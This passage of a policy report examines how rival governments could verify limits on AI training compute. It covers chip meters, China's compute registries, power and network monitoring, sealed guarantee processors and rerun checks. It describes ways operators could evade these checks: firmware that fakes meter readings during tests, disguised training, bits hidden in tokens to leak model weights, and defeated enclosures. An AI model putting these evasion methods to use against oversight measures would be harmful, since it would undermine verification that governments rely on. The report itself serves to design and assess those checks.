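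Security blocks would take up very little of the chip. Petrie estimates that each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 has two computing dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and that SMIC can fit about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. At that density, 10,000 blocks would occupy about 3.5 square millimeters, or 0.4% of the two dies' combined area. Running the blocks would be more of a burden, since a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 100 million licenses at every renewal.

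An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them. In the main design, each block stores only the authorizer's public key, so there is no secret to steal, which avoids the copied-key problem that weakens attestation. But a dishonest maker could leave the blocks out of some chips or route work around them, so inspectors would still have to audit the design and take sample chips apart. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. A government that designs and manufactures the chips itself would be much harder to stop.

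Licensing is politically difficult because anyone who issues licenses can also withhold them. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each license, but in a US-China agreement that would let each government shut down the other's data centers by refusing approval. A meter that only counts use would be easier for both governments to accept.

The chips already contain counters of that kind. According to Ansari, an H100 can track its floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic over NVLink. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest option because the circuits already exist, but also the least secure, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. An owner who managed to load altered firmware could change the reading, and the chip's maker could do so at any time. Ansari would use adapted counters for domestic rules,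 where operators cooperate, and sealed guarantee processors for international agreements.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four levels, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. If work began now, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, based on the development and rollout times Ansari cites. This estimate assumes that leading chip companies do the work, and each Chinese chipmaker would have to do it too.

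### Why equal readings can mean unequal work

Even perfectly honest meters could disagree, because there are several reasonable ways to count.

**Number formats.** A chip can store numbers in 16 bits (FP16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them each second. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8, so a simple count of operations rises twice as fast in FP8. The Ascend 950 supports Huawei's own 8-bit format, HiF8, as well as standard FP8, and runs both at the same speed, according to the trade site Converge Digest. A FLOP count would not include operations in formats such as INT8, which the older Ascend 910C supports, because they use whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers.

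**Sparsity.** Many of the numbers in an AI model are zero or close to it. Nvidia's chips can skip half of the multiplications if the developer arranges the zeros in a fixed pattern. A meter could count only the operations the chip performed or all the operations in the full calculation, which would be twice as many. The H100 speeds above are for "dense" work, in which the chip skips nothing.

Most AI work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and each chip maker designs its own circuits, called matrix units, to do this. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) explains that a processing element in an Ascend chip can multiply and add up 64 pairs of 4-bit numbers at once. If a calculation has 80 pairs, the hardware must run twice, with zeros filling the empty places. A meter that counted the hardware's full capacity would record 128 pairs on this chip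 but 80 on a chip that worked in groups of 16. Developers usually choose sizes that fit the hardware, so the difference should be small in a large training run, but a cheater could make it large on purpose.

The 4-bit formats also need extra multiplications to scale the numbers back up. Huawei's HiF4 needs one for every 64 numbers and Nvidia's NVFP4 needs one for every 16. Counting them would change the total by only about 2%, so negotiators could ignore them.

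A meter that counts operations would include repeated and wasted work. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later, which can add about a third to the operations in a training run. They need to do this more often on chips with less memory. Runs also crash and restart from an earlier point. Epoch AI describes how DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A meter on those chips would have recorded a lot of computation that produced no finished model.

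The basic step in AI computing is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. This usually counts as two operations, but firmware could count it as one. Firmware could also count only the operations done in the chip's matrix circuits. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a meter might count clock cycles instead, which is simpler but includes time when the chip is waiting for data. If an inspector assumed that every cycle was fully productive, a chip working at 40% of its capacity would appear to have done two and a half times its actual work.

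These differences multiply. Suppose one meter counts each multiply-and-add as two operations and includes skipped zeros and recalculated results, while another does none of these. Even if both counts were reported honestly, the first meter could record more than five times as many operations as the second for the same training run (2 × 2 × 4/3).

### Reaching the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold

A cluster's size, speed and efficiency determine how long it takes to reach a threshold:

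days = threshold ÷ (chips × peak rate × utilization × 86,400)

The peak rate is in operations per second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. For 10,000 H100s using FP16 at 40% utilization, the calculation is 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (10,000 × 0.989 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400), or about 29 days.

Huawei's current chip is the Ascend 950. The 950PR version is mainly for running finished models, while the 950DT is also for training. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei would rent out clusters of Ascend 950 chips in China from September 30 and abroad from November 30. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported that the first 950DT cluster began work in November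 and cost about $150 million. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 a chip, that would buy at most 7,500 chips, so 10,000 chips is a realistic cluster size for the near future.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives both versions a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 8-bit formats and twice that in FP4. Epoch AI's production estimates imply about 0.78 × 10<sup>15</sup> in FP16 for the older 910C.

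| 10,000 chips | Peak rate per chip (10<sup>15</sup> a second) | Days at 40% utilization | Days at 30% | Days at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, FP16 | 0.989 | 29 | 39 | 59 |
| Nvidia H100, FP8 | 1.979 | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| Ascend 910C, FP16 | 0.78 | 37 | 49 | 74 |
| Ascend 950, FP8 | 1.0 | 29 | 39 | 58 |
| Ascend 950, FP4 | 2.0 | 14 | 19 | 29 |

At 40% utilization, the meters on the H100s in FP16 and the Ascend 950s in FP8 would both reach the threshold in 29 days, but the Ascend chips would have done all their work with less precise numbers. If both clusters used FP8, the H100s would reach it in half the time.

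Run lengths in the table range from 14 to 74 days. Utilization on Ascend chips is especially hard to guess. Epoch AI expects it to be lower than on Nvidia chips because Huawei's software is less mature, but the gap should narrow as the software improves. The peak rate also depends on the product. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* reports that a card built around the 950PR reaches 1.56 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in FP4, not 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, which would lengthen the shortest run in the table from 14 days to 19.

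An inspector without a meter could still show that some runs stayed below the threshold. At 100% utilization in FP4, 10,000 Ascend 950s would need nearly six days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a five-day run on them could not have crossed it. But this method would leave most month-long runs in doubt. A meter would settle those cases if both sides agreed on what it counted.

### What a common unit would require

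The two governments would first need written counting rules. They could agree, for example, to count a multiply-and-add as two operations, leave out multiplications that the chip skipped, and include recalculated results. The meters should also keep a separate total for each number format, because a combined total can't be split up later. With separate totals, the governments could change the conversion factors without replacing the meters.

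Choosing those factors would be the most contentious part. One option is to weight each operation by the length of its numbers, so that an FP16 operation counts as much as two in FP8 or four in FP4. This would give the H100 almost the same score in FP16 and FP8, and the Ascend 950 the same score in FP8 and FP4. Epoch AI's "H100-equivalents" produce similar results, with a 950 counting as about half an H100 and a 910C as nearly 0.8. If the threshold were 10<sup>25</sup> operations in FP16 or the equivalent, the 10,000 Ascend 950s in the example would need 58 days to reach it at 40% utilization, whichever format they used.

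Weighting operations by bit length measures how much of the hardware a developer used, but thresholds are a rough guide to how capable a model might be. Huawei and Nvidia both want developers to train in 4-bit formats. If a model trained that way turns out nearly as capable as one trained with the same number of operations in FP16, the weighting would count only a quarter as much computation for it. A plain count of operations would treat the two models alike, so it is probably the safer choice for a limit on dangerous capabilities, even though it is a worse measure of hardware use.

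Each government would also notice which factors suited its own chips. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FP4 operations a second, nearly seven times as many as the Ascend 950. A low factor for FP4 would let American developers do far more computing under the same limit.

Test workloads could show whether the meters followed the rules. Inspectors can work out by hand that multiplying two grids of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers takes about 1.1 trillion operations. They could run this calculation on an H100 and an Ascend 950 and check that both meters rose by the same amount. Further tests could cover zeros, awkward grid sizes and each number format.

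To find the conversion factors, inspectors could train the same small model to the same level of performance on both chips. If the Ascend meter recorded 30% more operations than the Nvidia meter, the factor for that kind of work would be 1.3. The factor might not hold for a model a thousand times larger. It would also go out of date as either company improved its software, so the agreement would need a schedule for repeating the tests.

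Inspectors would calibrate a random sample of the chips in service, since a maker could prepare special chips for testing. They wouldn't need the maker's secret keys or circuit designs, because they would know the correct reading in advance. A meter's accuracy is therefore easier to check than whether anyone has copied its key.

Firmware could still detect a standard test and count correctly only during that test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions only when they detected a laboratory test. Inspectors could make this harder by varying the test calculations and mixing them with the data center's ordinary work. They would also have to repeat the calibration after firmware updates, and compare the firmware on the tested chips with the firmware listed in the other chips' attestation reports.

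### China's own registers of computing power

China has started to register and measure its domestic computing capacity, though for commercial reasons. *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), explains that users have trouble finding computing power, moving work to it and using it well. The capacity is spread across regions, owners and chip designs that don't work together easily.

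The industry ministry's action plan aims to solve this by building a national market for computing power. Each computing resource would get a unified code that records its owner, industry, location, type and specifications. National, regional and industry platforms would register these codes, collect measurements and statistics, and match buyers with sellers. The ministry wanted the standards and rules largely in place by 2026, and most of the country's public computing power connected by 2028.

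Local governments are putting this into practice. In June 2026, Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration invited companies to supply computing power through the city's monitoring and dispatch platform. Suppliers that join must connect their systems to the platform and report the type and scale of their computing power. They are responsible for the accuracy of their applications, and those that perform well may receive financial support.

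These platforms mostly deal in capacity and time. The action plan encourages companies to sell computing by the "card-hour", one accelerator for one hour. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), another CAICT report, describes services that pool GPUs and NPUs and sell them in measurable amounts through one interface. A bill for card-hours would show how long a customer rented the chips but not how many operations the chips performed. As in the threshold example, that number could vary several times over.

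The official unit for capacity is the "P", or 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The Chinese news site Huanqiu puts China's AI computing at 1.88 million P at the end of March 2026. That would equal about 1.9 million H100s if the figure is for FP16, or about 950,000 if it is for FP8. Chongqing's city government (2026) wants 100,000 P available for dispatch by 2027. It could meet that target with 100,000 Ascend 950s rated in FP8, or with 50,000 rated in FP4.

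China may soon define its units more carefully. In May, CGTN (2026) reported on a national guideline for metrology, the science of measurement, in AI. According to *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (Tang, 2026), the market regulator issued it jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. Huanqiu reported that the guideline covers the efficiency of computing power, algorithms and data, and calls for measurement equipment based on Chinese intellectual property. The institutions that do this work could later help calibrate chips for a treaty. But if they settle on a Chinese unit before any talks begin, negotiators may have to reconcile two official systems, as engineers did with SM2 and ECDSA.

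A foreign inspector could not rely on the platforms' data as proof of compliance. The platforms cover public computing power, meaning capacity that its owners offer to others, so they could miss a company's private cluster or a military one. Suppliers report the figures themselves, and Chinese authorities run the platforms. The action plan asks third parties to assess the reliability of computing services, but their job is to protect customers. Suppliers also have a reason to exaggerate, because officials have targets to meet and may reward large contributors, whereas a treaty limit would tempt them to report too little.

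The records could still help inspectors check China's declarations, because companies are creating them now, before any treaty gives them a reason to hide chips. If a data center had registered 20,000 accelerators in 2026 and China declared only 10,000 there a few years later, inspectors could ask what had happened to the rest. China would first have to share the original records, and inspectors would need bills or customers' accounts to confirm that nobody had changed them.

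## Checks that do not rely on the chip maker

Trusting a meter inside a chip requires trusting the company that designed the chip. Off-chip verification instead checks AI computing from outside the chip. Every accelerator takes up space in a building, draws electricity, exchanges data with other machines and produces results that another computer can recalculate. In principle, inspectors can check all of these for both Huawei Ascend chips and Nvidia GPUs.

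| Method | What inspectors check | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | The number of chips and any movement in or out | Declared chips are present and stay there | What the chips compute | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | The current a chip draws | A chip is doing something it did not declare | What the undeclared work is | Tests on single GPUs |
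| Network monitoring | Data crossing the data center's boundary or passing between servers | Traffic matches the declared work | Secret work that produces no traffic at the monitored point | Designs, with no full hardware demonstration |
| Sealed guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | Data and instructions entering and leaving a chip | How much computing the chip did, and of what kind | Anything that bypasses the processor | Two to four years away at best |
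| Rerunning samples | Declared code, data and results | Declared work really produced the declared results | Work that nobody declared | Exact on identical hardware, uncertain across makers |

All but the simplest of these methods need new equipment, and both governments have to trust whoever builds it.

### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that this could start immediately. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors and five included tamper-proof cameras.

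A camera can help confirm that a chip is switched off, though it cannot show what the chip is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten would use this only if no other check gave enough assurance. The operator would then cut the power, and inspectors would keep verifying that it stayed off. This works equally well for US and Chinese chips, but the owner loses the use of them.

Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. Governments could therefore let more inspectors in now or spend years on equipment that would let them admit fewer.

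### Power draw

Different kinds of AI work draw electricity in different patterns. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested whether an outsider could use these patterns to recognize training. The researchers attached a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognize at the moment when the chip updated the model.

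Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as running a finished model. An improved version of the software caught 48% to 88% of cases that used the most effective disguise, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98%.

Software that learns from examples may not work on other equipment. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published software on new recordings from another H200 setup. One version mislabeled every recording of a model reading its prompts as training. The measuring equipment and workloads differed, which may explain some of the errors. But if the software performs poorly on a second set of recordings from the same type of GPU, inspectors cannot assume it would work on an Ascend chip.

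Kimpson tested an alternative that does not need examples of forbidden work. The inspectors first record the chip's current while it does the work its owner has declared, such as answering users' questions or sitting idle. Their software then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. In the test, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

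This approach suits a world with two chip suppliers because inspectors make the recordings on the chip they will monitor. Software trained on Nvidia's chips doesn't have to recognize an Ascend chip's behavior. But Kimpson tested only one Nvidia GPU and one small model, so the method still needs a trial on Ascend hardware.

The original recordings are the weak point. Inspectors would soon notice if they forgot to record one kind of declared work, because the alarm would go off almost constantly whenever the chip did that work. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the software may treat training as normal and never raise an alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later run some training of their own to test the alarm. They would also need recordings from several days, because software given only one day's recordings flagged 29% of the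 same work on other days.

False alarms would be a serious problem in a large data center. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms at the same time, as would happen in a large training run. A real data center would also run many models, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a long list of declared work.

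Inspectors can also use power readings to calculate an upper limit on hidden computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives this limit for a given power reading. Kimpson reports that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work, because they then know how much electricity that work needed, and only the rest could have powered anything else. Inspectors would have to work out the limit separately for Ascend chips, which do a different amount of computing per unit of electricity.

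### Network traffic

A secret training run is of little use if its results can never leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway to record everything that enters or leaves a data center without showing the contents to inspectors:

1. All data between the data center and the outside world passes through the gateway.
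2. The gateway calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of each batch of data and sends only the hash to the inspectors.
3. The operator stores the data itself.
4. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work.

An operator can't substitute innocent data later because its hash would not match. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. As with chip teardowns, about 3,000 random checks would probably expose an operator who had misreported 0.1% of the records.

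The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in technical details of the traffic, such as its exact timing. It overwrites or standardizes those details before sending the data on.

The gateway does not detect secret computing whose results stay inside the building, and it fails if the building has another connection to the outside. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built a demonstration device, which they expect to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 billion. But other researchers have built similar filtering devices that can handle that speed.

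Inspectors could also monitor the network inside the data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that record a random sample of the data passing between racks or servers. A large training run must move a lot of data between chips, so inspectors could compare the sample with the traffic the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues would use power sensors as a separate layer, so that a cheater would have to defeat both.

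A simpler option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would have to inspect the cabling but would not need to see any code. New training methods that need less communication could weaken the limit.

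### A sealed guarantee processor

The most ambitious proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler processor, called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor checks what the AI chip does and signs a report. This could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing anything else about the model.

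In the strongest design, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this an interlock. The guarantee processor encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, which also lets it identify the chips that are working together. It can repeat a small part of the AI chip's calculations to check the results. Inspectors can treat the AI chip as a black box, so Huawei would not have to reveal how an Ascend chip works. They would still need to confirm that the chip had no other way to communicate.

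The best place for the interlock is a compromise, because a guarantee processor closer to the chip can monitor more of its traffic but has to keep up with faster connections. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with nearby chips over NVLink, and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests starting with the network card, which handles the slowest of these flows. Data center owners can replace this card without Nvidia's help, and Amazon already uses its own in Nvidia systems. But traffic that stays on NVLink does not pass through the card. Huawei uses one protocol inside and between cabinets, so its systems may have no equivalent card in the same place. Engineers would probably need a separate design for these systems and some help from Huawei.

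**Tamper response.** A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough if the guarantee processor only checks past work. If the processor also has to enforce limits, the enclosure must react to tampering before anyone can disable the processor. One design builds a mesh of fine wires into the enclosure's walls. Cutting a wire changes the mesh's electrical properties, and a detection circuit then erases the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign reports. A battery keeps the circuit running if someone disconnects the power.

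The enclosure could also respond to tampering by destroying the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. Governments would worry about a rival using this as a remote weapon, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A false alarm could still destroy an expensive chip.

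No enclosure is likely to keep out a determined government for long. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts that state attackers can probably defeat the best available enclosures, and O'Gara and colleagues treat protection against such attackers as an open research problem. Enclosures are also harder to seal because they must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. To cheat on a treaty, though, a government would have to open thousands of enclosures without leaving signs on any that inspectors might examine.

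Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* puts deployment at two to four years if the devices are easy to integrate, assuming a project that costs $10 million to $100 million. Building the feature into new chips would be slower, because those chips would take roughly four to eight years to replace older ones in frontier AI work. The shorter estimates are probably optimistic for a system that has to work on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware.

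**Performance loss.** *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a rough estimate that encrypting all the data an H100 sends over NVLink would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%. These figures cover only encryption. Ansari points out that nobody has established how much performance a chip would lose if all its data went through a second processor, which would also be a single point of failure. The Ascend-CC tests suggested that Ascend chips could also need extra encryption hardware.

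### Rerunning samples of declared work

Inspectors can test a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run. The developer saves snapshots of the model at random moments and gives the inspectors a hash of each one. Later, the inspectors choose two neighboring snapshots. The developer supplies the first snapshot and the code and data used between the two, and the inspectors check that repeating the training from the first snapshot produces the second.

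Rerunning declared work can't reveal undeclared work, so inspectors also need to account for the chips' time. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days and inspectors verify 95% of that time. At 40% utilization in FP16, the other 5% could supply about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The unverified time at twenty such data centers could add up to the threshold.

The developer's code and data are valuable, so the rerun has to take place in a data center that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to arrange.

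#### Why honest reruns give different numbers

Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

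AI chips split the work of adding billions of numbers among many circuits. Each type of chip divides the work differently, so each adds the numbers in a different order. The same chip may also change the order when it handles a different number of requests at once. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the rounding method and order of addition in Nvidia's matrix circuits are among many unspecified details, so an inspector can't look them up.

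The differences start tiny but can grow during training, because each step builds on the last. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how two types of Nvidia GPU can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but make very different individual predictions. An honest developer could therefore fail a test that required an exact match. Rerunning only the short stretch of training between two snapshots gives the differences less time to grow.

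The problem mostly disappears if the inspectors use the same type of chip, along with software that fixes the order of the calculations. They can then run the model once and look for an exact match (*DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek released such software with its V4 model in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed. But *EigenAI* (2026) found that a single chip architecture was still necessary, because even successive generations of Nvidia GPUs round some calculations differently.

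#### Checking an Ascend run

An inspector with only Nvidia chips could not expect to exactly reproduce a run on Huawei's Ascend chips, because the two companies' matrix circuits group numbers differently and Huawei has its own 8-bit format. There are four ways to deal with this.

Inspectors who rerun a model could accept small differences in its output and reject large ones. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2025 test of this approach by Rinberg and colleagues on Qwen3-30B, a Chinese language model. The model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from about 152,000 possibilities, so someone who controlled every choice could hide about 17 bits in each token. Rerunning the model and rejecting unlikely choices reduced this to about 0.1 bits per token, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

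Cankaya and colleagues calculate that even that small tolerance could, in the worst case, let a cluster of 200,000 GPUs leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Rerunning an Ascend chip's work on an Nvidia chip, or the reverse, might need a wider tolerance, which would leave more room for cheating. Inspectors would have to measure how much the two chips' results normally differ before setting that tolerance.

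*Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that rewrites common AI calculations so that different hardware performs them in the same order. This could make it possible to compare results from different chips exactly, but someone would have to write and test an Ascend version. Using it would probably slow the chips down, because software cannot change the order of addition inside a matrix circuit. Developers would have to use the library for both the original run and the check.

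A program on an ordinary computer could imitate an Ascend chip by reproducing its rounding step by step. Cankaya and colleagues report that researchers have already built accurate models of Nvidia's matrix circuits. Doing the same for Ascend would require Huawei's help or a lot of testing. The program would suit only small samples because it would run far more slowly than the chip.

The simplest solution is to **use the same chips**, by putting Ascend chips in the facility that checks Ascend runs. Inspectors don't have to trust these chips with secrets if network monitors prevent the chips from sending anything out. Inspectors could pick the chips at random from working data centers and check a few results by emulating the chips in software. China would likewise need Nvidia chips to check American runs. This is the most promising of the four solutions because it needs the least new research,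 although each government would have to let its rival keep some of its chips.

### Who builds the measuring equipment

Each side has reason to distrust devices made by the other. An American power sensor in a Chinese data center might secretly collect information about Chinese models, and a Chinese-made sensor might falsely report that everything was normal.

One response is to publish the design. Ansari notes that FlexHEG's designers recommend basing the guarantee processor on an open-source root of trust such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Google helped start OpenTitan, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra for data center chips. Chinese engineers can examine both designs for hidden functions, even though American companies did much of the work.

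A chip's published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to check a chip from design through production, finds none sufficient alone, and recommends combining several.

Chips made with older factory processes have larger features, which are easier to examine. An ordinary microscope can show details down to about 200 nanometers, while smaller ones need an electron microscope. The US and China both have factories that can make these older chips, so neither would depend on the other for them.

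The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser applied an extreme version of this idea to nuclear inspections. They built a radiation-measuring device around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with only a few thousand transistors. Its designers could not have planned back then to cheat a future warhead inspection.

Old chips are fast enough for radiation measurements and probably for some power sensors. They are too slow for a guarantee processor, because the proposed FlexHEG network card has to encrypt 800 billion bits a second. Inspectable hardware is therefore most realistic for the simplest checks.

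One side could supply 100 identical sensors and let the other choose 50 at random to take apart and install the rest. If five of the 100 had hidden changes, the teardown would have a 97% chance of including at least one. This is affordable for sensors but less so for complete AI servers. Random selection won't expose a flaw in the agreed design, so an open design is still useful.

**Parallel devices.** The two sides could each attach a sensor to the same power cable and compare readings. This would give two independent measurements, as a receiver gets by using both GPS and BeiDou. If the readings disagree, something is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which sensor is at fault. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the answer that at least two give.

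Cankaya and colleagues apply the same principle to their network gateway. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without processing it, gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to inspectors, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes and that they are correct. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines them. The two sides never have to trust the same processor, so the system suits rival governments better than FlexHEG, which requires both to trust one processor and its enclosure.

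### The record from arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem when trying to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, because the owner can't show them the detailed measurements without revealing the weapon's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed system that takes the measurements and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. Britain and Norway jointly built one in a project that began in 2007.

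Power monitoring could use an information barrier too. Detailed power readings might reveal something about a company's models, so a sealed device could analyze the readings on site and report to inspectors only whether the work matched the declaration.

Warhead inspectors can look for general properties, such as the presence of plutonium, or compare a warhead with a template, which is a recording of one they know is real. The hard part of using a template is proving that the recorded item is authentic. Kimpson points out that recordings of declared AI work serve as templates and have the same weakness, because inspectors need proof that the chips' owner ran only the declared work during the recording.

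Inspection equipment has also caused disputes. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors used an X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. In March 1990, Soviet officials moved several missiles out unscanned during a disagreement about how the scanner should operate. An AI agreement would need detailed rules on what each sensor may record and who may see it, and the two sides should test those rules before inspections begin.

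*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends borrowing seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring but notes that people have reportedly broken some of the older seals. Using several kinds of seals together would make it harder to break them on thousands of servers unnoticed.

The most discouraging precedent is the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways to check material from dismantled nuclear weapons. They developed measuring systems with information barriers, but the governments never put them into regular use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) concludes that inspectors could verify rules for data centers within a few years if governments made a serious effort. But judging by the nuclear record, agreeing on the equipment could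 take at least as long as building it. Washington and Beijing could start with power sensors and network gateways, which they can test on a few ordinary servers without opening a sensitive site or waiting for a treaty.

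## Whether tracking rules push buyers to the other side's chips

If a US tracking requirement persuaded customers to switch from Nvidia to Huawei, Washington would learn more about a shrinking share of the world's computing. Opponents of the Chip Security Act predict this outcome. Their main example is a dispute in the summer of 2025 over the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia made for China.

### The dispute over the H20

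The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025. The next month, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, and in mid-July the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more, according to Tang (2025) in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*.

On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to get into a device. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Two days later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which proposed using location features on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern".

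The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on July 31. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice, in which the regulator said it did so because US lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

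Nvidia denied that evening that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then published a blog post arguing that chips should never have a kill switch, a feature for disabling them remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* concluded that much of the post was really addressed to lawmakers in Washington.

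A commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, still demanded convincing proof that the chips were secure. On August 10, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, and reminded buyers they could choose not to buy it.

The regulator was right that American lawmakers wanted location features and that American researchers had designed ways to disable chips. Under the offline licensing that CNAS described in 2024, a chip slows down or stops when its license runs out. But a published design doesn't show that Nvidia had built anything like it into the H20, and CPO Magazine noted that no public evidence supported the accusation.

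The claim about location was closer to the truth than the claim about remote shutdown. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that tracks where a customer's GPUs are, and said it had no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Nvidia could evidently locate some of its chips when their owners cooperated, which is very different from hiding a tracker in the H20.

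A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. China opened a review of the US memory maker Micron on March 31, 2023, and announced on May 21 that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. A supplier can therefore lose many sales within two months of an accusation, whether or not the government publishes evidence.

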